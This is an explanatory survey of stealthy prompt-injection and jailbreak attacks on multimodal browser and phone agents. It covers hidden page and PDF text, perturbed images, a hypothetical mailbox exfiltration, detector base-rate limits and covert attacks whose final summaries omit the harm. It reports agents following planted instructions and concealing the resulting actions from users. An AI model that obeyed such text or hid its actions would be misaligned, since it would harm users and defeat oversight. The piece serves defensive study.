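# Stealthy jailbreak attacks on multimodal AI agents: what hides them, how stealth is measured, and why it matters in deployment

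## Multimodal agents, jailbreaks and who could notice an attack

A multimodal agent is an AI system that takes in images, text or sound and carries out actions such as clicking, typing or calling tools. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, extended to accept pictures as well as words. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui et al., 2025) divides such a system into four parts: the model, a planning component, a memory, and tools such as web search or a database. Ordinary users already have access to agents like this. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser has an agent mode that views web pages and clicks and types for the user, and Google has built similar abilities into Chrome.

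If an agent reads email from a stranger and can also send email, the stranger may be able to steer it, sometimes without anyone noticing. Researchers use "stealth" to mean how far an attack escapes a particular observer, so the term is meaningful only once we know who could observe the attack and what each observer can see. That depends on how agents perceive their environment.

### The agent loop

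An agent repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a set of 910 test tasks on self-hosted websites, describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step t, the environment is in some state sₜ, such as a particular web page. The agent receives an observation oₜ that covers only part of that state and chooses an action aₜ, which produces a new state sₜ₊₁ and a new partial observation.

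Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, add what goes into the choice of action:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here f is the language model, p is the user's request, Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory (every action and observation so far) and Mₜ is memory that persists between tasks. The "~" means the model samples its action, so it can act differently in the same situation.

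Observations accumulate in this formula, so a message that the agent read at step 3 can still affect what it does at step 9. The formula also puts the user's request on the same side of the bar as everything the agent has read. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model therefore works over one mixed context, with no built-in and verifiable way to tell a privileged instruction from untrusted content. As a result, the agent can treat a sentence in an email as a command.

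The loop runs until the agent finishes or hits a step limit. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) allowed agents built on Anthropic's Claude models 15 steps per task and open-source ones 20. Agents often have only a few actions to choose from. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, they have ten, and they cannot switch tabs or leave the website they started on. Commercial browser agents have much more freedom.

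### The views of a page

An agent can receive the same web page in several forms. The HTML is the source code the browser uses to build the page. The accessibility tree is a structured version that browsers prepare for assistive technology such as screen readers; *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes it as a subset of the page's full structure, containing only the elements that matter for presenting the content. A screenshot is a grid of coloured pixels. Koh and colleagues added a marked screenshot, with a numbered box around everything clickable, so that the agent can name "element 14" instead of working out coordinates. On phones, *BeSafe-Bench* pairs the screenshot with a compressed list of the interface's components. Some agents also use captions, or written descriptions of images, and Xu and colleagues list tampering with image descriptions among the ways to mislead an agent's perception.

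Agents often get more than one view at once. At each step in *ANGLER*, the agent receives the task, the page's address, its previous action, the accessibility tree, and a screenshot of the visible part of the page.

The user normally sees only the rendered screen, while an agent that reads the page's HTML can take in text that the browser never draws. This difference can also help the defender. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design in which the browser hides embedded frames from the agent if they come from sites unrelated to the task, so a person sees the banner advertisements and the agent does not. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were designed to manipulate both the person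 and the person's AI assistant.

### Three attacks that share a name

Broadly, a jailbreak is an input that makes a model or agent do something its developer's or operator's rules forbid. In research on agents, the word covers at least three situations, which differ in who attacks whom.

In a direct jailbreak, the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, meaning one by the system's primary user, that is meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. In Siu and colleagues' more formal definition, the user's objective lies outside the set of objectives the agent should ever pursue. Two recent phone benchmarks test direct jailbreaks. *MobileJailBench* (2026) assumes a malicious user, who may also place material in carriers such as the phone's clipboard. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) measures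 what phone agents do on real devices and apps when the user simply asks for something harmful.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a page, email or image that the agent will read. Siu and colleagues require both that the instruction behind the agent's action came from an unauthenticated source and that the action does not serve the user's objective. The second condition is needed because agents often have good reason to follow outside instructions. For example, a user who asks for help with a recipe wants the agent to use the oven temperature on the recipe page.

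One of Siu and colleagues' own examples shows that the line is harder to draw than their definition suggests. A recipe site gets the agent to pay for the ingredients with a particular one of the user's cards. They count this as a security breach because only the user should pick the card. But paying serves the order, so by their definition no indirect prompt injection has occurred, and the source condition in their combined security test would allow the payment.

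The remaining case combines the two. A stranger's email might get an agent to send scam messages, a request its safety training would lead it to refuse if it came from the user. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review that catalogues 116 jailbreak attacks, separates how an attack enters from what it aims to do. It counts an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, and excludes injections that merely redirect a permitted task. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user, as do Siu and colleagues, so neither has a separate name for this kind of injection.

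Other papers use "jailbreaking" more loosely. Mao and colleagues illustrate "agent jailbreaking" with a user who asks for 20 apples and an attacker who causes the agent to put 10 bananas in the cart, which breaks no safety policy. The usage is still defensible if the operator's rules include "take orders only from the user", because then every successful injection breaks a rule. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that prompt injection and jailbreaking are "often conflated". *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) tests whether forged warnings and permission dialogs on the screen can override an authorised task, and it distinguishes this from jailbreak research for much the same reason. Anyone comparing results on "jailbreaking agents" therefore needs to check first which attacker each paper assumes.

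Third-party attacks matter most for stealth. Their instructions come from outside, so the user is the victim and also one of the people who might notice the attack. By contrast, a user who jailbreaks a model already knows about the attack, so it only has to get past the provider's safeguards.

### One mailbox, start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper asks a browser agent to summarise nine unread messages. Eight are ordinary, but the ninth, which looks like a supplier's newsletter, contains instructions that an outsider wrote for any agent that reads it. The outsider wants a copy of a bank statement stored elsewhere in the mailbox.

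The agent first observes the inbox as a screenshot and an accessibility tree with nine unread rows. It opens the messages one at a time, returning to the inbox after each, and the text of each message becomes a new observation. The fifth message is the newsletter containing the attack, and its text joins the trajectory like any other. If the attack fails, the agent opens the sixth message. If it works, the agent searches for the bank statement, forwards it to an outside address, returns to the inbox, reads the remaining four messages, writes a tidy summary and stops.

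Developers worry about similar scenarios. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks the agent to summarise unread email and the agent forwards tax documents to an attacker. It also describes an attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker, in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter.

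Six things could have revealed the attack: the user looking at the message, a detector reading the input, the model's own judgement, a check on the action, the final answer, and a later review of the log.

The user is, in principle, the first who could notice an attack. The bookkeeper could open the newsletter and might find it odd, if the instructions appear on the rendered screen at all. People do have an advantage over agents in spotting such dangers. Ding and colleagues built 300 tasks in which the user's request is harmless and the danger comes either from the environment, such as a phishing page or a pop-up, or from carrying out the task itself. Environmental dangers are often obvious to people, yet nearly all the agents did worse on them. Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm in at least one of three runs on 54.7% of the environmental tasks, compared with 40.4% of the others. But to use this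 advantage, the bookkeeper would have to inspect every message, which would leave little need for a summary.

A detector is a program that labels an input, conversation or action as an attack or as harmless. Chrome runs one on every page its agent visits, in parallel with the model that plans the next step, and blocks actions based on content the detector flags as aimed at the agent. Parker concedes that it cannot flag everything. A detector that reads only text also cannot check words inside a picture.

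The model itself may also recognise the newsletter's instructions as an attack and ignore them, but safety training helps less when the original request looks harmless. When Ding and colleagues rewrote their harmless requests as openly malicious ones, the agents did far less harm. With the harmless wording, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73.0% of tasks in at least one of three runs. Splitting the work among several agents raised that figure to 92.7%, because the subtasks no longer carried enough context to reveal the harm. The models' safety behaviour mostly appeared in the first few steps and rarely returned later. A model asked to summarise email has nothing to refuse in those first steps, and it reaches the newsletter only when it is well into the task. Not all of the tasks in the study involve planted instructions, so the percentages don't measure how often an injection succeeds, but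 the timing problem also applies to the mailbox.

Checking the agent's actions is the most likely way to catch the forwarded statement. Chrome passes each proposed action to a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or vetoes it. The critic receives only metadata about the action and none of the page's unfiltered content, so text in the newsletter cannot reach it directly. Forwarding a bank statement does not help produce a summary, which is grounds for a veto. Google Cloud describes the same check as part of Chrome's automatic browsing for employees. Chrome's agent also tries to get the user's permission before it sends a message, and OpenAI designed the Atlas agent to ask before sending email. A confirmation request gives the bookkeeper a chance to notice the attack by seeing the action instead of the message.

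The outsider could also attempt something less noticeable. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a test scenario in which the agent marks an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. They deliberately chose harmful acts that resemble what the agent is already doing. Neither Parker nor OpenAI lists marking an email as read among the actions that need confirmation, and it is a normal step for an agent working through an inbox.

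The harm is done by the time the agent gives its final answer, and the answer may not reveal it. Dziemian and colleagues regard this concealment as a neglected part of the problem, because users tend to look only at an agent's final response. In the bank statement case, the summary could be completely accurate but not mention the forwarding. In the deadline case, the omission is itself the harm, and only someone who already knows about the deadline could spot it. Researchers who grade agents only on their final answers can miss the harm too. Mia and colleagues found that attacks can have a low success rate on final responses even when the agent's planning, memory and tool use were unsafe earlier in the run. They tested two small models, so the size of that gap may differ in larger ones.

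The user could still notice an attack in the work log, where Chrome's agent lists each step as it goes, and then pause or stop the agent. Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. They think the same of a model's written reasoning, which leading providers mostly do not show users in raw form. Their view seems too pessimistic for nine emails, since a forwarded bank statement would stand out to anyone who scrolled through the log. It is much more convincing for a task with hundreds of steps.

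Even a careful reviewer would find it easier to learn what the agent did than why. A perfect check would need to link each action to the input that caused it, but Siu and colleagues treat this link as an idealised function that in practice has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. The link is even harder to recover when planted text enters the agent's memory and takes effect in a later session, because that session's log may contain the harmful action but not the source of the text. When several agents share the work, a reviewer would have to read all their logs together, because *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review covering 284 distinct attacks, warns that messages that look harmless individually can add up to malicious behaviour.

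## What stealth means and how it is measured

Whether the forwarded bank statement in the mailbox example counts as hidden depends on whether someone reads the agent's work log or only its summary. Stealth is therefore a relation between an attack, an observer and the conditions under which that observer works:

stealth(a, o, c) = 1 − P(observer o notices attack a | conditions c)

Whether an observer notices an attack depends mostly on their attention, their time and what they can see. They may be looking for attacks, half-watching, or out of the room. They may have two seconds or an hour, and they may see the rendered screen, the HTML, the log or only the final answer. A change in any one of these can make an obvious attack undetectable.

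Some papers measure stealth against a single observer. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025), which studies attacks that sway a web agent's choice between items on a page, measures stealth by how often a detector identifies the manipulated item. A different detector, or a shopper looking at the same page, could identify it much more or much less often.

### Three hard cases

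Suppose a huge pop-up covers the page, and the agent clicks it while the user is at lunch. By the definition above, the attack has perfect stealth against that user, even though the pop-up isn't hidden. The user suffers the same loss as if it had been disguised, and a defender who counts only well-disguised attacks would miss this one.

The definition needs careful use here, because the attack goes unnoticed only because the user is away, not because the pop-up is disguised. Testing the same observer twice, once distracted and once attentive, shows the difference. An attentive user would almost certainly see the pop-up but would still miss a well-disguised attack. Other observers, such as automated detectors, may be monitoring the agent while the user is away, and whether they detect the attack also matters. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that text detectors missed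 nearly all of one set of malicious pop-ups, while a detector that received screenshots caught about three quarters of the pages containing them.

The bookkeeper can't see text that the browser never draws, however long or carefully they read the newsletter. Finding it requires a different view, such as the HTML source. Even a program that reads the hidden sentence there may not recognize it as an attack, and the agent may read the sentence and obey it.

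The hardest case to detect is a harmful action that looks like part of the task, such as marking an email about a deadline as read. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests detectors on 8,400 emails in two versions. The versions have the same professional body and differ in one clause, which in the attack version claims an authorisation the user never gave. Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, could barely tell them apart, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

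Reading the email more closely would not have helped much, because whether the clause is an attack depends on what the user allowed the agent to do, and the email doesn't contain that. The same words would be harmless if the user had given the authorisation. An observer who also sees the user's instructions has a real chance of noticing the attack, so a useful description of the observer's view has to include what they know about the task as well as which page they see.

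### Success, obfuscation and concealment

Stealth is separate from success, though the two are easy to confuse. An attack is stealthy but fails if the agent ignores the newsletter's instructions and nobody ever finds them. An attack can also succeed without being stealthy, for example by getting the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter, which people would notice within hours.

Attackers often don't need stealth. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes a search that found no compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would have to use an input that people can't distinguish from a harmless one. An input that is harder to distinguish could still give the attacker deniability or delay detection, but an attacker who couldn't make one could usually attack another way.

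Success and stealth affect each other in agents, because an attack can disrupt the task the user asked for. *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of attacks on phone agents, notes that users easily notice an attack that makes their original task fail, so it considers whether that task was completed when scoring stealth. One of the agents in the study tended to go off course after an attack, which revealed the attack. A more capable agent would be more likely to carry out the attacker's request and still finish the user's task. If so, attacks may become stealthier as agents improve, even if attackers' methods stay the same.

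People sometimes also call obfuscated wording stealth. An attacker might scramble or encode a sentence so that a filter fails to recognise it, but a person who sees the scrambled text on the screen may find it very strange. The disguise can therefore make a filter less likely to notice the attack and a person more likely to, while a plain, polite sentence may get past both.

Concealment is a narrower kind of stealth, which concerns whether the user can detect the attack afterwards from the agent's final answer. An attack can be well hidden on a page and still fail at concealment because the agent reports that it has forwarded the bank statement. An attack can also be concealed when its instruction was readable on the page, if the final answer never mentions it.

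### Measuring changes to an image

Many image attacks work by altering pixels slightly, so that a model responds differently to a picture that looks more or less the same to a person. Each colour value in an ordinary digital image runs from 0 to 255. Researchers usually cap the change to any single value, often at 8 or 16, and write the cap as 8/255 or 16/255. If δ is the list of changes and ε is the cap, the rule is

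max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

This limits the largest change but doesn't show how much the image changed overall. For that, researchers often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared differences between the original values xᵢ and the altered values yᵢ:

MSE = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every value changes by 8, the MSE is 64. Dividing 255² = 65,025 by 64 gives about 1,016, and ten times the base-10 logarithm of that is about 30.1 dB. An attack limited to 8/255 can't have a lower PSNR than this, because no value can change by more than 8.

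*Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) points out that PSNR depends only on the size of the change, not on the underlying picture. This makes it easy to calculate but a poor guide to what people see. For example, an attacker could change only one value in a hundred, by 80. The MSE would again be 64 and the PSNR 30.1 dB, but the image would have bright or dark specks scattered across it.

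In *Quantifying Visual Image Quality*, Duanmu, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered one photograph in seven ways and adjusted each version to an MSE of about 300, or a PSNR of about 23.4 dB. One version is slightly brighter or darker overall, another is blurred, and another is noisy. The versions look drastically different in quality even though their PSNR is about the same.

Part of the explanation is masking, where detail in a picture makes nearby changes harder to see. In the noisy version of the photograph, equally strong noise is less visible on a patterned scarf than on a face. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) shows that relying on the pixel limit can be badly misleading. Under an ordinary cap of 4/255, changes were visible in flat areas such as sea and sky. When a method put the changes mostly into textured areas, they were very hard to notice,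 even though the largest change averaged 14.5. This probably matters for agents, since web pages and app screens are full of flat backgrounds, while most research on perceptibility uses photographs.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, tries to get closer to human vision. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) describes it as the product of three terms, which compare the two images in small neighbourhoods:

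SSIM = luminance similarity × contrast similarity × structure similarity

Luminance means brightness, and structure means the pattern of light and dark. SSIM equals 1 only when the images are identical. It did separate the seven versions of Duanmu and colleagues' photograph, scoring 0.98 for the change in brightness, 0.80 for noise and 0.74 for heavy JPEG compression. But its lowest score, 0.43, was for a rotated copy, even though rotation leaves a picture's content intact. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) documents other odd results. In one pair of images, a slight difference in the grey of the dark regions dominated the score. In another, SSIM was high in the bright regions, where the visible differences were arguably largest.

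Careful papers therefore don't treat a small pixel limit as proof that nobody will see the change. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and the paper does not call any of the changes imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean SSIM of 0.89 at 8/255. Measured by LPIPS, another perceptual distance, its changes were about as large as those from cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it. Some were visible on close inspection, so the paper does not claim that they are invisible.

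### Disturbing an output or delivering an instruction

An image attack that few people can see is a serious threat to an agent only if it makes the agent do something the attacker chose. Attack success rates don't always measure whether it does, because some evaluations count any change in the model's output as a success.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured separately how often an altered image disturbed a model's answer and how often it inserted the attacker's target. They altered photographs and screenshots, within a limit of 16/255, to make models produce a target phrase such as a web address. They then asked four small open models ordinary questions about the clean and altered versions, collecting 6,615 pairs of answers. By a simple text comparison, the altered image disturbed the answer in 66.4% of pairs. Only 50 pairs (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's target,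 and two contained the target phrase itself.

Liu and Lao describe the gap as roughly 90-fold, which fits the 66.4% figure. They also had another language model judge the answers, and it found a substantial change in 46.6% of pairs, which makes the gap about 62-fold. The judge's reliability is a little uncertain because the "human labeller" in the paper's check was Claude Opus 4.7, so the agreement score compares two models.

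The overall average also combines very different results across models. BLIP-2 was undisturbed in all 2,205 of its pairs, while the other three were disturbed in more than 99% of theirs. Even for those three, the attacker's content appeared in only about 1.1% of answers. Liu and Lao tested one combination of methods on models with fewer than four billion parameters, so their results don't show that image attacks in general are harmless. They do give reason to check what a headline success rate of 60% or 80% counts as success. If it counts a model describing a dog as a collage of text, the attacker has gained very little, and the user has a strong hint that something is wrong.

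The PSNR in this experiment was about 25.2 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 14 levels out of a permitted 16, so the alteration wasn't subtle. In a single manual test, Liu and Lao gave one of the altered screenshots to GPT-4o, which mentioned the distortion and read the original content correctly.

### What people notice

Asking people is the direct way to find out whether they can see a change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey of 330 people recruited online. Each person judged 50 pictures of birds, ten originals and four altered versions of each. More than 80% of answers were correct for pictures altered at 8/255, and a majority were correct at 4/255, but people did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255.

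*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports far lower detection rates for a different attack. Participants judged 25 altered and 25 clean images, and identified 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. In the other study, people usually noticed the changes at the same 8/255 limit.

| Pixel limit | PSNR if every value changes by the limit | Average SSIM in *RAID* | Noticed in the 330-person survey | Noticed in the 50-image study |
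|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | – | a majority | – |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 0.85 | over 80% | 27.4% |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 0.63 | – | 42% |
| 32/255 | 18.0 dB | 0.47 | – | – |

The attacks differed, which may explain much of the gap, but the conditions differed too. Survey participants first saw examples of a strongly altered and a barely altered picture, and they saw every bird in five versions, which they could compare. Both help people spot changes, and an agent's user would have neither.

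Participants in the 50-image study also raised false alarms, wrongly labelling about 2% of clean images as altered in the 16/255 test and about 7% in the 8/255 test. Some of the 27.4% may therefore have been lucky guesses. A noticing rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a person who calls everything suspicious would be counted as noticing every attack.

A second experiment in the same paper compares four attack methods at a pixel limit of 16/255. All 40 images were altered, but participants were told that exactly half were and asked to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They picked one method's images 84% of the time, another's 54%, and each of the other two's about 30%. Because participants had to choose half the images, the four rates had to average 50%. The results show convincingly that some attacks are much more visible than others at the same pixel limit,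 but the 30% doesn't mean that people would notice those attacks 30% of the time.

Measuring stealth also requires deciding what counts as noticing. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tests hidden audio instructions in 600 trials with people and scores awareness (hearing something odd) separately from comprehension (understanding what was said). The distinction matters for defence because a user who hears a strange noise may ignore it, while one who understands an instruction to send a file has a reason to stop the agent.

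Most of these studies told participants to look for something wrong. Someone who is cooking dinner while an agent books flights has no such warning, so the detection rates are probably closer to an upper limit on what users would notice than to an average. *MobileProbe* is also limited by its sample. Its raters judged the realism of attacks without knowing where they came from, which is good practice, but they saw only 20 examples, all from attacks that had already worked.

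### What detectors catch

Most detectors give each input a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the detector raises an alert. Liu and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate as the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags every input detects 100% of attacks.

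Fixing the false-alarm rate and then comparing detection rates is more informative. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at a 1% false-alarm rate because a system screening everything an agent reads will see far more harmless items than attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) applies the same idea in a working detector. The operator picks a target false-alarm rate, and data held back from training determine the threshold. Choosing the threshold on the same harmless examples used for the test, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* acknowledges doing, slightly favours the detector, because a real operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

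Another common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUROC is useful for comparing detectors without choosing a threshold, but a detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. A detector that scores every attack above 90% of harmless pages and below the other 10% has an AUROC of 0.9. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches no attacks, because the highest-scoring pages are all harmless. For this reason, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates ranking quality from the quality of decisions to allow or block. The distinction affected a comparison in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), where a detector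 that trailed its rival elsewhere ranked inputs better once the false-alarm rate had to stay below 10%.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) argues that a detector should score an injected instruction within the document that carries it, because testing the instruction alone measures something else. It also discusses attacks that get a very low score. If a system treats a low score as evidence of safety, such an attack passes as safe, which may be worse than having no detector.

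### When attacks are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. Over a million pages, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with an attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless pages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 alerts are real. In general, if π is the share of pages with an attack, T the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real (the precision) is

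precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

In this example, half of the alerts would be real only if the operator cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless pages.

*PIDS-Bench* shows the same effect with measured rates. When one input in ten is an attack, 89.3% of its fine-tuned DeBERTa detector's alerts are for real attacks, but the same detector's figure drops to 7.0% when one input in a thousand is an attack. Published test sets often contain a large share of attacks, so precision on a test set can be far higher than an operator would see in practice.

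An attack can still go unnoticed after the detector flags it. If the alerts go to a security analyst, that analyst has to read about 112 of them for every real attack, and may well stop reading carefully long before reaching it. If the system blocks flagged pages automatically, no analyst is needed, but users lose access to one harmless page in a hundred and may ask someone to turn the detector off.

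False alarms also add up within a page. Liu and colleagues' pages of comments and issue reports had 6.717 text segments each on average, and their combined text detector wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless segments in that category. If a single flag condemns the page and the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate per page is

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 0.155

or about 15.5%. By the same arithmetic, an agent that reads ten such pages would meet at least one false alarm in about 81% of its tasks.

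Independence is a strong assumption. If something about one site's style triggers the detector, the errors will cluster on the same pages and fewer pages will be affected. If every segment on a page gets the same result, the rate per page stays at 2.48%. The true rate probably lies between that and the rate under independence, and the only way to find it is to count whole pages or whole tasks. For one of its harmless sets, *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports the share of tasks with at least one flagged item.

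### Harm and concealment together

The outcome that should worry a user most is a harmful action that they never learn about. Its probability is

P(harm and concealed) = P(harm) × P(concealed given harm)

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) measures this kind of stealth in agents that use tools. It divides successful attacks into covert ones, where the agent's final answer gives no sign of the injected action, and overt ones, where it does. The ordinary attack success rate is the sum of the covert and overt rates.

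The ordinary success rate can miss large differences in stealth, as two attacks on Llama 3.3 70B show. Each ran on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. The first succeeded in 32.14% of them and the second in 32.46%, so by the usual measure they were about equally dangerous. But covert successes, in which the user would have seen no sign of harm, made up 2.63% of all runs for the first attack and 23.81% for the second. That is about 8% of the first attack's successes and 73% of the second's.

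Reporting both factors helps because a defence can change one without the other. When Lee and colleagues added a check on each tool call, the more covert attack's success rate fell from 32.46% to 5.16%. That is a large improvement, but about four fifths of the attacks that still succeeded were covert. Anyone relying on users to report problems would hear about very few of them.

The measure depends on judging whether an answer reveals the attack. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, and its judgements agreed well with human labels on the sample they checked. They looked only at the final answer, so a user who watches the work log or asks a follow-up question might discover an attack that they counted as covert.

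Some studies count an attack as successful only if it is also concealed, which makes their success rates look low beside those of other studies. In most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer concealed that it had done so. Those rates are joint probabilities of harm and concealment, so comparing them with an ordinary attack success rate would be a mistake.

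The same reasoning extends to several observers, but multiplying their separate miss rates is reliable only if the misses are independent. If a detector misses 10% of attacks and a user independently misses 50%, then 5% escape both. But an attack that looks like a normal part of the task may get past the detector and the user for the same reason, in which case up to 10% would escape both. The correct calculation multiplies the detector's miss rate by the user's miss rate on the attacks that the detector missed.

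### Why a fixed test set overstates detection

All of the detection rates above come from a particular collection of attacks, so they show only how often a detector catches existing attacks. An attacker who sees one attack fail can write another. The operator therefore needs to know how the detector performs on the attacks it handles worst, and its detection rate on those may be much lower than the average.

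In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. This shows that a near-zero rate on a fixed test set is weak evidence of security. The figures don't predict how often an ordinary scammer would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power.

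The problem is worse when developers use known attacks to build the defence. A detector trained on a public collection can learn what those attacks have in common and do well on a test drawn from the same collection without learning much about attacks in general.

An operator can trust a measured false-alarm rate more than the detection rate reported with it, because the people who write ordinary web pages aren't trying to set off the detector. The false-alarm rate can still drift if the agent starts visiting different kinds of sites.

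## Attacks that users do not notice

The bookkeeper in the mailbox example could miss the attack for three reasons. The agent may read something the user can't see, the user may be away or may watch without really checking, and the agent's summary may leave the attack out.

Few experiments test whether users notice instructions planted to attack an agent. Most experiments with people test how well they catch an agent's mistakes or resist manipulative page design, while the largest experiments with planted instructions involve no users. Any estimate of how often real users would notice an attack therefore has to combine the two kinds of research.

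### What the agent reads and the user cannot see

In a small, harmless demonstration for *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked each for a complete worked answer sheet. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. A PDF can also carry machine-readable text, which software extracts separately from the picture of the page. In one version of the quiz, this text included a sixth problem that a person looking at the page couldn't see.

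Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge in the ordinary version. In the altered version, they also solved the sixth problem correctly. Solving an extra quadratic equation is harmless, but the user had asked for answers to the quiz, and text the user couldn't see had added to the work.

The invisible text also contained requests for the assistants' provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly complied with any of these, which would look odd in a quiz, but they went along with the request that looked like a quiz question. This fits the hard case from the previous section, in which the harmful action resembles part of the task.

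Both assistants also disclosed the extra problem. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the problem was in the file's text but not on the printed page, and Codex made a similar remark. A teacher would have learned about the sixth problem by reading either sheet, or found one answer too many by counting. The attack therefore failed at concealment, even though its text was invisible on the page. Howard ran each assistant once on each version and had no control over how it processed the PDF, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

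Users can also miss things that are in plain view. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, point out that people decide where to look from contrast, colour and layout, whereas an agent that works from a page's code tends to process elements in the order they appear. The agent may therefore overlook a faint opt-out link that a person would spot. Agents probably also pick up things that people miss. Most people skip the small grey print at the bottom of a page, but an agent reading the code may give it as much weight as the headline.

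Searching a page's code for invisible text gives a defender only limited protection, because it misses text that the browser displays normally but the user has no reason to read.

### Users who are not watching

Much of the appeal of an agent is that the user can do something else while it works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, a research interface for supervising a browser agent. Eight said they wanted to leave the agent running, do other work and review the result later. People already leave agents unattended. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

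Users don't necessarily watch an agent more closely when its task is short. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) is about the brief, unpredictable pauses in which a user waits for an agent. It notes that oversight tools generally assume the user has the time and motivation to inspect the agent's work deliberately. A user who is waiting an unknown number of seconds has little reason to start such an inspection.

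Users can do some oversight before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the results. Controls set in advance can limit the damage from an injection, but planning can't reveal one because the agent hasn't yet read the page that contains it.

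Planning may even give users false reassurance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that the developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This shortcut saves time and works reasonably well when the main risk is that the agent misunderstands the request. It works badly against an injection, which succeeds by making the agent depart from a plan the user has already read and approved.

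### Watching without checking

Even a user who watches the agent may miss an attack. The closest experiments test other problems, including dark patterns, which are interface designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes, that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

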